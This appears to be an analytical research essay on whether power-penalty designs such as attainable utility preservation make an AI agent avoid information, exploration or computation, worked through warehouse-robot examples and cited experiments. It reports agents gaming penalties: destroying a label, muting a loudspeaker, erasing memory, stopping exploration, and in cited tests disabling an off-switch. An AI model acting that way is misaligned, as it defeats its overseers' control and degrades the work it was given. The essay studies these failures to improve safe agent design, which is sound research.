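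With the long route available, the condition fails at every positive λ. Whitmeyer gives a simple check for cases where the number of possible acts is finite. The condition holds only if the agent's best act for the task changes at every belief where its best plan for some auxiliary goal changes. The robot's best plan for getting through the door switches from one lever to the other when b passes 1/2, but its best act for the delivery is the long route on both sides of 1/2.

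In Whitmeyer's medical example, a safe middle option has the same effect. A doctor treating a hand that may be sprained or broken can leave it alone or put it in a cast. If the two injuries are equally likely, any evidence about which it is will help her. Now suppose she can also prescribe exercises, which are better than leaving the hand alone if it is broken but worse if it is sprained. She will prescribe them when she is unsure, and weak evidence won't change her mind, so it is now worthless to her. Adding surgery would not have this effect, since she would choose it only if she were confident that the bone was broken and out of place.

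Designers who want to limit power in general will choose auxiliary goals that cover much more than the task. A delivery robot would then pass Whitmeyer's test only if its best delivery plan changed at every belief where the best plan for any of those goals changed, including goals that involve storerooms it never needs to enter. A narrow task can hardly meet this condition, so an agent with a narrow task and a broad penalty will refuse some free information, however small λ is. It may still accept most information, including all that matters. At λ = 0.1, for example, the warehouse robot fails the test and would turn down a label that is correct 70% of the time, but it would still read the accurate label and gain 0.15.

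## Does the incentive depend on how power is calculated?

The threshold of 0.4 comes from fixed-belief power, which assumes that a robot standing in front of an unread label will never read it. A designer could instead use power with learning counted, which assumes that the robot can look before it acts. An unread label then already adds to the robot's power, so reading it adds less. Designers also have to choose what to compare the robot's power with and which changes to penalize. The formulas below come from published work that does not apply them to the warehouse.

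### Counting what the robot could still learn

Suppose the robot could still read the label one step later if it did nothing now, and that reward one step later is worth 0.9 times as much. For any goal beyond the door, reading at the next step and then pulling the marked lever is worth 0.9, which is better than the 0.5 from guessing now. The robot's power is therefore 0.9 before it reads and 1 afterwards. For the delivery, reading is still worth 0.2 more than taking the long route, so the robot refuses to read only if λ is above 0.2/0.1, or 2. Waiting doesn't avoid the penalty, because reading at the next step would add the same 0.1 to the robot's power.

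Some of the penalty moves from reading the label to uncovering it. If the label is under a cover that takes ten steps to unscrew, reading it is worth only about 0.35 to any auxiliary goal, so guessing is better and the robot's measured power is 0.5. Removing the cover raises its measured power to 0.9 before it has read anything. The robot therefore has little reason to avoid reading a label in plain view, but it still has a reason not to uncover a hidden one.

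The first AUP formula, from 2018, accounts for what an agent could learn. It calculates how well the agent could achieve a goal by averaging over what the agent might observe next, taking the best action for each observation, and repeating this for later steps. The calculation therefore includes the plan of reading the label and then pulling whichever lever it marks. It also covers a fixed number of steps without discounting, so reading the label now would add nothing to the robot's power if there were still time to read it later.

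The 2020 formula doesn't settle the question because Turner and colleagues define it for a Markov decision process, where the agent always knows the current state. A label could give such an agent no new information. Turner and colleagues also tested agents in SafeLife that saw only the 25 by 25 cells around them, but they measured reward and side effects, not whether the agents avoided looking at things.

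To use AUP where some facts are hidden from the agent, a designer needs a way to estimate what the agent could achieve without knowing them. Researchers study this problem with partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), and their estimates rest on different assumptions about how much the agent will find out.

At one extreme, *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes systems in which the agent receives no information while it acts and must follow a fixed sequence of actions. This case corresponds to fixed-belief power. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes two more optimistic estimates. One, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one step. The other, the MDP approximation, averages what the agent could get in each possible state if it knew the state.

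| What the estimate assumes | Power before reading | Added by reading | The robot refuses to read if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot will learn nothing more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The robot can read the label at the next step | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| All uncertainty ends after one step (QMDP) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| The robot already knows the state (MDP) | 1 | 0 | It never refuses |

QMDP gives 0.9 even if there is no label. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) has an example much like the two levers, in which an agent must guess and can expect only 0.5. QMDP values the agent's position at the discount factor, because it assumes that the agent could wait one step and then guess correctly. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that such overestimates are systematic. Starting from the same values, one step of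 the exact calculation never gives a higher result than QMDP, which never gives a higher result than the MDP approximation.

Overestimating what the robot will find out therefore weakens its reason to stay ignorant, and the MDP approximation removes that reason. But a penalty based on the approximation also can't discourage the robot from gaining power by learning, which a designer might want the penalty to do. The designer would also have to keep the approximation out of the robot's planning for the delivery. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) shows that planners that use it don't take actions whose only benefit is information, so a robot that planned its delivery this way would have no reason to read the label, even without a penalty.

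### Dividing by current power

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) divides the penalty by the total value that the agent could achieve for the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. For the robot with fixed-belief power, reading the label adds 0.5 to a power of 0.5, so the penalty is λ × 1 and the threshold for λ falls from 0.4 to 0.2. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, the robot would leave the label unread.

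The division matters more for an agent that knows less. With ten levers instead of two, only one of which opens the door, the robot's guess is worth 0.1 and reading adds 0.9. Under the undivided penalty, the robot refuses to read when λ is above about 0.22. Division raises the penalty to 9λ and lowers that threshold to about 0.02. Counting learning in the power calculation prevents this, because the robot's power is then 0.9 before it reads, however many levers there are.

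### Destroying the label

So far it has made no difference whether the penalty applies to the robot's level of power or to its change in power compared with doing nothing. The choice does matter if the robot can tear off and destroy the label. When the power calculation counts learning, destroying the label lowers the robot's registered power from 0.9 to 0.5.

Suppose that a penalty on the level applies once, to the power the robot has after it has dealt with the label, and that tearing off the label takes no effort. The robot's scores are:

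- read the label and pull the right lever: 1 − λ
- leave the label alone and take the long route: 0.8 − 0.9λ
- destroy the label and take the long route: 0.8 − 0.5λ

Destroying the label scores higher than leaving it alone at any positive λ, and higher than reading it at any λ above 0.4. So the old threshold returns, and the robot's behavior above it is worse than before, because a robot that ignored the label would have left it for the next robot or a person.

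The robot's fixed-belief power is 0.5 with or without the label, so it gains nothing by destroying the label. The incentive comes from penalizing the level of power and using a measure that counts learning. It resembles the incentive to smash a vase to lose the option of smashing it later. Under a measure that counts learning, disabling its own camera would lower the robot's power as much as destroying the label. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that disables its vision so that it won't find any messes, but that robot has no power penalty, and the fault lies in its reward for a clean room.

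A penalty on the absolute change in power relative to inaction discourages the robot from destroying the label, since it deducts 0.4λ for the lost power. If the penalty applies only to increases, the robot neither gains nor loses by destroying the label, and might do so just because the label is in the way.

A penalty only on decreases looks best for learning, because the robot can read freely but is penalized for destroying the label. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) propose such a penalty, based on the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. They also tested their measure and AUP's, penalizing either decreases alone or changes in both directions. As in Turner's tests, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the off-switch, at least when the comparison was with a world in which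 the agent had never acted. They add that penalizing both directions can make it harder for an agent to make changes that people want.

### Information that would arrive anyway

Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty's effect also depends heavily on which situation it compares the agent's current one with. Suppose a loudspeaker is about to announce which lever is right, and the designer uses fixed-belief power. If the penalty compares the robot's current power with its power at the start, the robot incurs a penalty of 0.5λ for hearing the announcement, even though it did nothing to cause it. The robot could avoid the penalty by muting the loudspeaker.

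Krakovna and colleagues observed a similar problem in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. Agents penalized using AUP's measure or relative reachability took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it when the baseline was the starting state. They had no incentive to do this when the baseline was inaction.

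The stepwise inaction baseline in AUP is what would happen if the robot did nothing now. The robot would then hear the announcement, so hearing it incurs no penalty, while muting the loudspeaker incurs a penalty of 0.5λ if the penalty is on absolute change. This design therefore discourages the robot from blocking news that is already on its way, even though it also discourages the robot from reading a label.

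The penalty could also compare the current situation with one in which the agent had never acted. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt to collect the reward, then put it back to be smashed, because the penalty would otherwise have continued for as long as the vase was intact. Similarly, a robot that had read the label would be penalized at every step while it remembered what it read, so it would have a reason to erase the memory after making the delivery, if it could. The stepwise baseline applies the penalty only once.

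But comparing only one step at a time creates a loophole. The robot could ask a colleague which lever is right and get the answer one step later. Asking doesn't change its fixed-belief power, and once it has asked, the answer will arrive even if the robot does nothing more. The robot therefore learns which lever to pull without any penalty.

Turner and colleagues found this weakness for off-switches in 2019. In their example, an agent that disables the switch one step before its last opportunity gets a penalty of 1. Comparing the result with being shut down would give a penalty of 250 at their usual discount factor of 0.996. They suggest comparing the two courses of action after several more steps of inaction. This would also detect the delayed answer, since only the robot that asked would have received it by then.

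### News about power and information that confers it

Now suppose the robot knows which lever is right but thinks there is a 50% chance that the door's motor is dead. If it is, pulling the lever makes the delivery fail. A gauge shows whether the motor works. Whatever the gauge shows, the robot's best plan for every auxiliary goal is to pull the lever, so its registered power is 0.5. After it reads the gauge, its power will be either 1 or 0, so the average is still 0.5.

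The robot learns how much power it has when it looks at the gauge, but it gains power when it reads the label, because it learns how to use the door. The two cases differ in whether any possible finding would change the agent's best plan for some auxiliary goal. If none would, the agent's average registered power stays the same.

Many findings do some of each. If the robot could also try a side hatch, with a 30% chance of getting through, it would do so when the gauge showed that the motor was dead. Its power after looking would be either 1 or 0.3, which averages 0.65. The gauge would confer 0.15 of that power, because the robot would sometimes use the hatch as a result of reading it.

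Without the hatch, the gauge gives the robot no power, but the robot may still be penalized for looking at it. This depends on whether the formula takes the absolute value before or after averaging. Krakovna and colleagues apply the penalty to the state that the agent actually reaches. Power changes by 0.5 whether the motor works or is dead, so the penalty for looking is 0.5λ. In the 2019 formula, the Q-values are already averages over what might happen, and the absolute value applies to the difference between them. That difference is zero, so there is no penalty for looking.

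The gauge is useful for the delivery. Without it, the robot takes the long route and earns 0.8. With it, the robot earns 1 if the motor works and 0.8 if it doesn't, an average of 0.9. Yet a robot under the outcome-by-outcome penalty would refuse to read the gauge whenever λ is above 0.2. It would have a similar reason to avoid checking its battery or testing its gripper, even though it might learn that it is weaker than it thought. Penalizing this kind of learning seems to achieve little, since the learning doesn't help the robot achieve any of the auxiliary goals.

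### A single best guess

Some models treat the most likely state as true instead of keeping probabilities. A robot that thought the motor 60% likely to work would calculate its power as 1, and looking at the gauge could only lower that figure. If it thought the motor 40% likely to work, it would calculate its power as 0, and looking could only raise it. The expected change is −0.4 in the first case and +0.4 in the second. A penalty on the level of power would therefore encourage the robot to look when it overestimates its power and discourage it from looking when it underestimates its power. Reading the label would add nothing to its calculated power if the robot already treated one lever as certainly right.

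This assumes that the robot uses its best guess only to calculate power and otherwise plans with the true probabilities. If it planned with the best guess too, it would expect the gauge to confirm what it already believed, and would see no reason to look or to avoid looking. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* notes that traditional AI planning research often made a similar assumption, that the agent knows the initial state for certain and can predict every effect of its actions.

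In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agent's best guess underestimated its power. Its map initially showed every state as unreachable from every other, and the agent added routes as it experienced them, so exploring could only raise the reachability on the map. But the agent used the same updated map for its actual state and for the baseline, so a newly found route would often raise reachability from both, and the two increases would largely cancel out.

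The designer faces the same choice with the label. The robot incurs a penalty because the calculation compares its power after reading with the power it would have had if it had stayed ignorant. If the designer used the robot's new beliefs to calculate both, both would equal 1 and there would be no penalty for reading. The formulas for Markov decision processes don't specify which beliefs to use, because the agent's beliefs about the state never change.

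In *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact penalties, Naiff and Goel (2023) assume for a related measure that the agent doesn't tamper with its own world model to cheat itself. A robot that leaves a label unread meets this condition because it doesn't change its model.

### Scores from outside the agent

A designer can also keep the form of AUP's penalty without using the agent's own estimates of power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller AI models or simple rules. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious baseline action. Whether reading a label incurs a penalty depends on what the overseers score. An overseer that checks for damage might give reading the same score as doing nothing, while one that estimates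 how many doors the agent could open might score them differently.

They also adjust λ automatically, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a safe one. For example, with a target of 5% harmful outcomes and a step size of 0.1, each harmful outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each safe one lowers it by 0.005. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of harmful outcomes closely matched the target.

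This could go wrong if the harm came from ignorance and the overseers' scores penalized learning. Each accident would raise λ and make the agent less willing to learn what it needed to know. The loop would eventually end, because Overman and Bayati prove that the agent always chooses the baseline action once λ is high enough. If that action is safe, the accidents stop, but the agent also stops doing its work.

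### The designs compared

The table gives the average penalty for each design as a multiple of λ, with learning counted and no side hatch. A negative number means the robot's score rises. With fixed-belief power, each 0.1 for reading would become 0.5, and every figure for destroying the label would be 0.

| The penalty applies to | Reading the label | Destroying the label | Looking at the gauge |
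|---|---|---|---|
| Level of power | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute change, after averaging | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Absolute change, for each outcome | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Increases only, for each outcome | 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Decreases only, for each outcome | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

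## Can an agent avoid discovering options it has not yet imagined?

The warehouse robot knows what kind of thing it would learn from the label it leaves unread. An agent in an unfamiliar building knows much less. It may not know that the building has a side hatch, so it can't work out the penalty for learning to open it. But it may have noticed that when it searches a building, it tends to discover new things it can do, and that its score tends to fall afterwards.

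### What deliberate avoidance requires

An agent avoids information on purpose, because of a power penalty, only if:

- it foresees that some act, such as reading or searching, would reveal options;
- it expects the penalty after that act to depend on what its model will contain by then;
- it expects the penalty to outweigh what the information is worth for the task.

The robot can avoid a discovery even when it foresees it only vaguely. Suppose it comes across a dusty panel that has a 10% chance of naming the right lever and is otherwise blank. Wiping off the dust is worth 0.02 to the delivery instead of 0.2, and it raises registered power by 0.05 on average instead of 0.5. Because both figures shrink by the same factor, the robot still refuses whenever λ is above 0.4. But at λ = 0.6, wiping off the dust would lower its expected score by only 0.01 instead of 0.1.

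A robot with no foresight that mistook the label for a scratch on the wall might approach it and discover too late that it was a label.

Whether the robot expects its model to change matters as much. If it calculated its future power with its current model, it would expect a registered power of 1/2 whether or not it read the label, so it would read it. The robot's choice depends on its own forecast, even if that forecast is wrong. If the penalty does rise, the robot's later behavior depends on whether it learns from the error.

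### Belief as something the agent controls

A causal influence diagram is a picture of a decision in which arrows run from causes to effects and end at the quantities the agent is trying to maximize. For the robot, two routes lead from the decision about the label to the score:

- read or not → belief about the levers → choice of route → delivery reward
- read or not → belief about the levers → registered power → penalty

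Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, define a control incentive for such diagrams. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive on a variable if its decision can change its expected score through that variable. Their example is a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. She can have an incentive to control attendance, because her decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. Illness among the students also affects the results, but she has no incentive to control it because her decision cannot change it. Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score.

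The robot's belief meets this test in two ways, because it affects the score through both the robot's choice and the penalty. Reading the label changes the score by 0.2 − 0.5λ, entirely through the belief, so the robot has a control incentive at every λ except 0.4. The incentive by itself is harmless. An agent without a penalty (λ = 0) also wants to control its beliefs, as a pedestrian does when she looks both ways before crossing. If the belief affected the score only through the choice, Good's theorem would apply and the robot could never prefer a vaguer belief. It can prefer one because the belief also affects the penalty.

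The diagram doesn't show which route has the stronger effect. In an introduction to this kind of analysis, Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that a graph shows only whether an agent has an incentive to respond to something or control it, not how far it will do so. Working out the size and direction of the effect requires numbers.

There is also a technical gap. The theorem covers a single decision, while the robot makes two, since it first decides whether to read and then what to do. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways around this. One can treat the entire plan as a single decision, but then one can't say which step the incentive belongs to. Or one can hold the other decisions to a fixed rule, which seems safe for the robot. Once it has read the label, the penalty for knowing is the same whatever it does next, so its best rule is still to pull the lever it is sure of and otherwise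 to take the long route. (The approach works less well where other agents would adapt, as the competing manufacturer did when she could be seen to look.)

Carey and colleagues also show how a designer might remove a control incentive. A system rewarded for clicks on the posts it picks for a social media feed can gain by changing its users' opinions, because some opinions make clicks easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions. The posts may still change users' opinions, but the system gains nothing from it. The equivalent for a power penalty would be to calculate power from what the robot believed before it looked.

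They also warn that cutting one route achieves little if another variable serves as a proxy for the one the designer removed. For example, a penalty that ignored the robot's beliefs but counted the photographs of labels in its memory would discourage reading roughly as much as the original penalty did.

### Options the agent has no concept of

Unawareness means having no representation of a possibility at all. An agent that has never thought of hatches is unaware of them, while an agent that is unsure whether a hatch opens is only uncertain. An unaware agent assigns the possibility no probability, not even a low one, so the calculations for the label lack an input.

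*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models such an agent as a decision maker who is initially aware of only some of her available actions and can't perform the rest. She also has an action called explore, which leaves her in the same state but may reveal a new action. Her chance of success, D(j, t), depends on the number of actions still to find, j, and the number of times she has tried, t, including the current attempt.

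Repeated failure can raise, lower or not change the chance that the next attempt succeeds, depending on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each failed attempt, because fewer places remain. A mathematician looking for a proof becomes less hopeful, because each failure is some evidence that no proof exists. If she instead tries possibilities at random from a fixed collection, her chance stays the same.

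An agent can deliberately avoid discovering new actions only if it suspects that some exist, though it doesn't need to know how many. If it thinks its list of actions is complete, it has no reason to explore or to avoid exploring.

Whether the agent can learn to act well depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ..., which adds up its chances, on each attempt, of finding the last undiscovered action. If the sum is infinite, Halpern and colleagues have an algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible play, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee this.

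In the example of a finite sum, the first attempt has a 1/4 chance of finding the action, the next 1/9, and the next 1/16. The probability that she has found nothing after t attempts is (t + 2)/(2(t + 1)), which is 3/4 after one attempt and about 0.55 after ten. This probability approaches 1/2 as the attempts continue, so she has a 1/2 chance of never finding the action, even if she knows that it exists and exactly what reward it gives.

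The model contains no power penalty, but one could naturally be added to its rewards for exploring. The agent receives one reward for discovering something and another for finding nothing, and Halpern and colleagues assume that the reward for discovery is at least as large. In a longer version of *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) explain that discovery is the whole point of exploring. A power penalty could make discovery the less rewarding outcome, since a discovery can raise the agent's measured power while a failed search leaves it unchanged.

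Suppose the robot has searched unfamiliar rooms 20 times and found four new options. On average each find raised its registered power by 0.1. Only one of them helped with deliveries, by 0.1, so the average benefit was 0.025 per find. If the next room is like the others, searching it changes the robot's expected score by

0.2 × (0.025 − 0.1λ)

The robot therefore stops searching when λ is above 0.25. It can decide this from a track record, without knowing which particular option it would miss.

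This calculation counts only one delivery, so it probably overstates the appeal of avoidance. If the robot used each useful find for ten deliveries and the penalty applied only once, as with AUP's stepwise baseline, the threshold would be 2.5. An agent that will work for a long time therefore has good reason to explore early and accept the penalty. Penalizing the agent's level of power at every delivery would remove this reason, because the penalty would recur as often as the benefit.

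An agent that stops exploring too early also loses the guarantee. The algorithm of Halpern and colleagues stops only after enough attempts. With one state, a 10% chance of success per attempt and an allowed failure rate of 5% for the whole procedure, their formula requires 44 attempts, which leave about a 1% chance of missing a remaining action. An agent that stopped after five would miss it 59% of the time. So a penalty can leave an agent permanently worse at its task even when longer exploration would have succeeded.

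### When hearing of an option is enough

Discovering that an option exists differs from finding out whether it works, and a penalty may apply to either. Suppose the robot, still guessing between its two levers, notices a hatch. If it thinks the hatch has a 30% chance of opening, guessing a lever is still its best plan for getting through, so its registered power remains 0.5. Testing the hatch would raise this to 0.65 on average. The robot can therefore notice the hatch without penalty, but the penalty gives it a reason not to test the hatch.

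If the hatch looks 90% likely to open, noticing it raises the robot's registered power from 0.5 to 0.9, and testing it adds only another 0.05. When an option is this obviously useful, the robot incurs nearly all of the penalty as soon as it notices the option. Choosing not to test the hatch can't undo that, and only a general reluctance to explore could have prevented most of the penalty.

Economists have studied the same two steps in ordinary decisions. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defines the value of becoming aware of possible states of the world that a person has not thought of. He shows that this value and the value of information add up to a constant, so one falls as the other rises. The robot's penalty is similarly split between noticing and testing, though the total depends on how likely the hatch is to open.

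New awareness doesn't always raise registered power. A robot that has never considered that a doorway might be bricked up will register less power once it does. The earlier result that learning can't lower registered power on average assumed that the agent averages over every possibility, which an unaware agent can't do. If searching mostly turned up obstacles, a penalty on the level of power would encourage the robot to search. So the incentive to avoid exploring depends on what exploration has usually revealed, and I see no general reason why that must be options rather than obstacles.

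Learning can also leave an unaware agent worse off when no penalty applies. *The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) describes a decision maker who has correct probabilities for everything he is aware of and understands his actions and payoffs. Information can still have negative value for him, because he misunderstands what changes in his own awareness reveal and so makes worse choices. This effect doesn't depend on power, so setting λ to zero wouldn't remove it. Anyone who finds that an agent does worse with more information would need to rule out this effect before blaming the penalty.

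An agent can also learn of new options without searching for them. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, built an agent that begins unaware of some actions and some relevant facts, and learns about them from an expert. If the agent chooses badly, the expert may tell it that another action would have been better, so the agent learns that the action exists. In experiments on small and large problems, the agent learned to behave optimally. Innes and Lascarides assume that the expert knows the whole problem and never makes a mistake.

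The expert offers advice only if enough time has passed since she last did so, a better action exists, and either the agent's estimated loss is above a threshold or the task is dragging on. The agent can also ask her questions. If one added a power penalty to this arrangement, an agent that wanted to avoid hearing anything new could stop asking questions and work just well enough that she offers no advice. Accidental discoveries would be harder to avoid, since, as Innes and Lascarides note, an agent might lean on a button without knowing that the button is part of the task.

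### Avoidance without a plan

All of this assumes that the agent looks ahead. Many AI agents instead learn by trial and error, with training making them more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward and less likely to repeat those that led to low reward. If exploration tends to lead to higher penalties, training can make an agent explore less even if it has no concept of power and doesn't predict what it will come to believe.

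Such an agent may avoid information that a planner would accept. When λ = 0.3, a planning robot reads the label because following it earns 0.85 after the penalty, while the long route earns 0.8. A robot at the start of training hasn't learned what labels are for. If it picks at random among the long route and the two levers, it averages 0.6. If it reads the label first and still picks at random, the 0.15 penalty lowers its average to 0.45. The robot may therefore stop reading labels before it discovers their use. Without the penalty, it would average 0.6 either way, so nothing would discourage the robot from reading labels while it was still learning to use them.

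This requires a measure of power that already accounts for what labels mean, and a robot whose behavior does not yet do so. That could easily happen if the designers train the measure first. The usual protection is to make the agent try random actions for long enough, whatever its score.

Selection between agents can also produce avoidance. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A content recommender does this when it changes what its users like or drives some of them away. They found that meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns, can reveal an incentive to cause such changes that was hidden under ordinary training. In their toy version of content recommendation, strong meta-learners improved their performance by shifting their inputs. They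 also devised simple tests for the problem. Meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard method of learning the values of actions, both sometimes failed these tests but passed when the researchers applied their remedy.

A robot that stops reading labels changes its own future inputs, because it will encounter fewer labels. Suppose designers train 20 robots with slightly different learning rules and copy the ones that score best after the power penalty is subtracted. Robots that happened to explore less may be copied more often because their penalties are lower, although none of them ever compared exploring with not exploring.

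Turner has since cautioned against assuming that a trained agent aims at reward. In his view, reward during training strengthens some behaviors and weakens others, and the resulting agent need not care about reward or even represent it. A robot trained under a power penalty might therefore have lost the habit of reading labels without wanting a low penalty.

If the designer removes the penalty without further training, a planning robot starts reading at once, while one that has lost the habit of reading still doesn't read. The planner might also ask a colleague to take the label away, which the other robot has no reason to do unless training happened to reward something similar. The caution hardly applies to agents that choose by calculating the penalized reward of each course of action, because these agents do pursue that quantity, and the thresholds for λ describe them.

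### What the AUP agents were able to avoid

The experiments with AUP used both kinds of agent. Whether any of them could have reduced the penalty by staying ignorant depends on when the measure of power was learned.

The planning agents in the grid worlds already had perfect models, so they had nothing to avoid finding out. In the first of these tests, in 2018, the trial-and-error agent learned the values of the auxiliary goals before combining them with the task reward. The penalty applied only after this learning was finished, so this agent couldn't keep information out of the measure either.

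Turner and colleagues used a different order in 2019. Their trial-and-error agent updated its estimates for the auxiliary goals and the penalized score together, from the same experience. It moved at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly took the action with the best penalized score for another 2,000, so its own preferences began to influence the experience used to update the estimates. In principle, the agent could then have kept its measured power down by staying away from places that would have raised it, but there was probably little left to avoid. The worlds had only dozens of states, and 4,000 episodes of up to 20 steps gave the agent as many as 80,000 random moves.

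Learning both together can also discourage exploration for a reason unrelated to gaining power. Suppose the estimates start at zero, and the agent has learned that it could do fairly well on every auxiliary goal after standing still. An action it has never tried still has an estimate of zero for every goal. With the 2019 scaling and the default λ of 0.67, that action would incur a penalty of 0.67, the same as an action that really did ruin the agent's prospects on every goal. The penalty would fall once the agent had tried the action, but a cautious agent might never try it. The long random phase protects against this too.

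In the 2020 experiments with SafeLife, Turner and colleagues again separated the stages by freezing the network that estimates power before they turned on the penalty. The agent therefore couldn't influence what the network learned, but it could still influence the network's input, since the estimate depended on the part of the grid in view. An agent that avoided certain patterns might have received lower penalties, and readers could not tell from the published measures of reward and side effects whether it did so to protect the patterns or because of their effect on the estimate.

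The learning curves offer some indirect evidence that the penalty did not stop the agent from exploring. On one of the easier tasks, the reward of an agent without the penalty took 2 million steps to level off. The AUP agent started training on the penalized reward at step 1.1 million and had caught up by step 2.5 million, only 1.4 million steps later. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty was guiding the agent toward the task. On a harder task with more green patterns to preserve, the AUP agent earned less reward than the agent without a penalty. At the highest penalty weight, the AUP agent stopped moving and so stopped exploring, but this could simply be caution about side effects.

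Outside a game, it may be harder to keep the agent from influencing the measure. Overman and Bayati list the need to compute values for the auxiliary goals as one of the main limitations of AUP. In a large and changing environment, designers could hardly finish computing these values before the agent started acting. The measure would then have to be updated using whatever the agent chose to observe.

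A direct test would let an agent choose freely whether to look, and record how often it looked as λ rose. A planner using fixed-belief power should stop reading the warehouse label at λ = 0.4, and one that counts future learning should continue up to 2. Both should keep checking the number on the crate at any λ. If they stopped checking the crate too, the cause would be something other than the power gained by looking, such as a general reluctance to act. Switching off the penalty without retraining would then show whether the agent avoided looking because of planning or habit. For an agent built on a language model, a file describing extra tools could replace the label, and the agent's score would fall as it learned of more tools it could use.

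## Can an agent gain by not thinking or by keeping a crude model?

The label, the gauge and the hatch are outside the robot, so it learns about them by looking. An agent can also learn by working out what follows from things it already knows. Suppose crates block the warehouse's loading bay. The robot knows where every crate stands and which moves the rules permit, but it hasn't worked out that three of those moves, in the right order, open the bay. Since it has nothing left to look at, it would have to search through the possible sequences of three moves. There are 8,000 of them if 20 moves are possible at each step.

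Theories of rational choice usually assume an ideal reasoner, which already believes everything its evidence implies, so it doesn't need to search and can learn nothing by thinking. The robot has been such a reasoner until now, since it always knew its best plan for each auxiliary goal. Real agents have to compute, so *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes the value of external information from the value of internal information, which results from thinking.

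### What thinking is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard theory of this second kind of value, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), and related work. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to bring to the agent's eventual choice, minus what the computation costs in time or energy. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea back to the 1960s, when I. J. Good was among those who proposed it, as a way to control search in chess. They treat the result of a calculation as a kind of observation about how good each option is. If V(b) is the best expected reward the agent can see now, and b′ is its view after the calculation, then

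value of a computation = E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost

This version assumes that the agent stops thinking after one computation. Hay and colleagues point out that an agent that follows it tends to stop too early, because it often needs several computations to change its mind.

Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, proves that this value is never negative before subtracting the cost. The proof is Good's again: the agent can ignore the result and choose as it would have chosen anyway. But Tuisov's framework assumes that computations affect the score only through the final decision and their own cost. A power penalty calculated after the agent has deliberated breaks this condition. The agent can ignore what it worked out when it chooses what to do, but its registered power has still gone up. The value of the computation becomes

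E[V(b′)] − V(b) − cost − λ · (E[P(b′)] − P(b))

Liu (1999), summarizing a chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists two reasons not to compute: the gain isn't worth the time, or the result can't make a difference. Under the penalty, an agent may also refuse to compute because the result would make a difference to too many goals.

In the crate example, suppose the robot thinks there is a 25% chance that some sequence opens the bay. Leaving through the bay would raise the delivery reward from 0.8 to 1. The auxiliary goals all lie outside, and each is worth 1 if the robot gets out. The puzzle is formally a choice among thousands of levers, so any sequence the robot picked before searching would almost certainly fail. Its registered power at that point is practically zero, assuming the calculation allows for no further thinking. Searching adds 0.05 to the expected delivery reward and 0.25 to expected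 registered power, so it is worth 0.05 − 0.25λ, ignoring the time it takes. This is negative when λ is above 0.2. If the time is worth 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.16.

At λ = 0.6, completing the search would lower the robot's expected score by 0.1. Suppose it has been searching for some other reason, and what it has found so far makes it 90% sure that a way out exists, but it doesn't yet know which sequence works. Completing the search would then lower its expected score by 0.36, so the robot gains more by stopping as it becomes surer that a way out exists.

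Thinking is also easier to postpone than looking, because the robot can think about crates anywhere but can read a label only when it is nearby. If the penalty applies to the level of power at every step, a robot that does need the route should work it out at the last moment, because finishing ten steps early would mean ten more deductions.

### Calculating power takes thought

The robot gains by not thinking only if the penalty uses estimates that depend on the robot's own thinking. The exact Qᵢ in the AUP formula would count leaving through the bay whether or not the robot has found the way out. If a separate program calculated these values exactly, the robot would have no reason to avoid the search. But that program would have to solve the crate puzzle and every other puzzle that matters to an auxiliary goal, so the designer would have to supply the computation that the robot would otherwise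 avoid.

Designers will usually have to estimate empowerment. Salge and colleagues note that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so calculating empowerment exactly quickly becomes infeasible. In worlds without randomness, they try a sample of sequences and count the different outcomes. The estimate rises toward the true value as the sample grows. In one of their test cases, a randomly chosen sequence leads to the same outcome 91% of the time and to each of nine others 1% of the time. The true empowerment is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. By their formula, ten samples produce fewer than two of the ten outcomes on average, for an estimate of less than 1 bit, and 100 samples produce about 6.7, for an estimate of about 2.7 bits.

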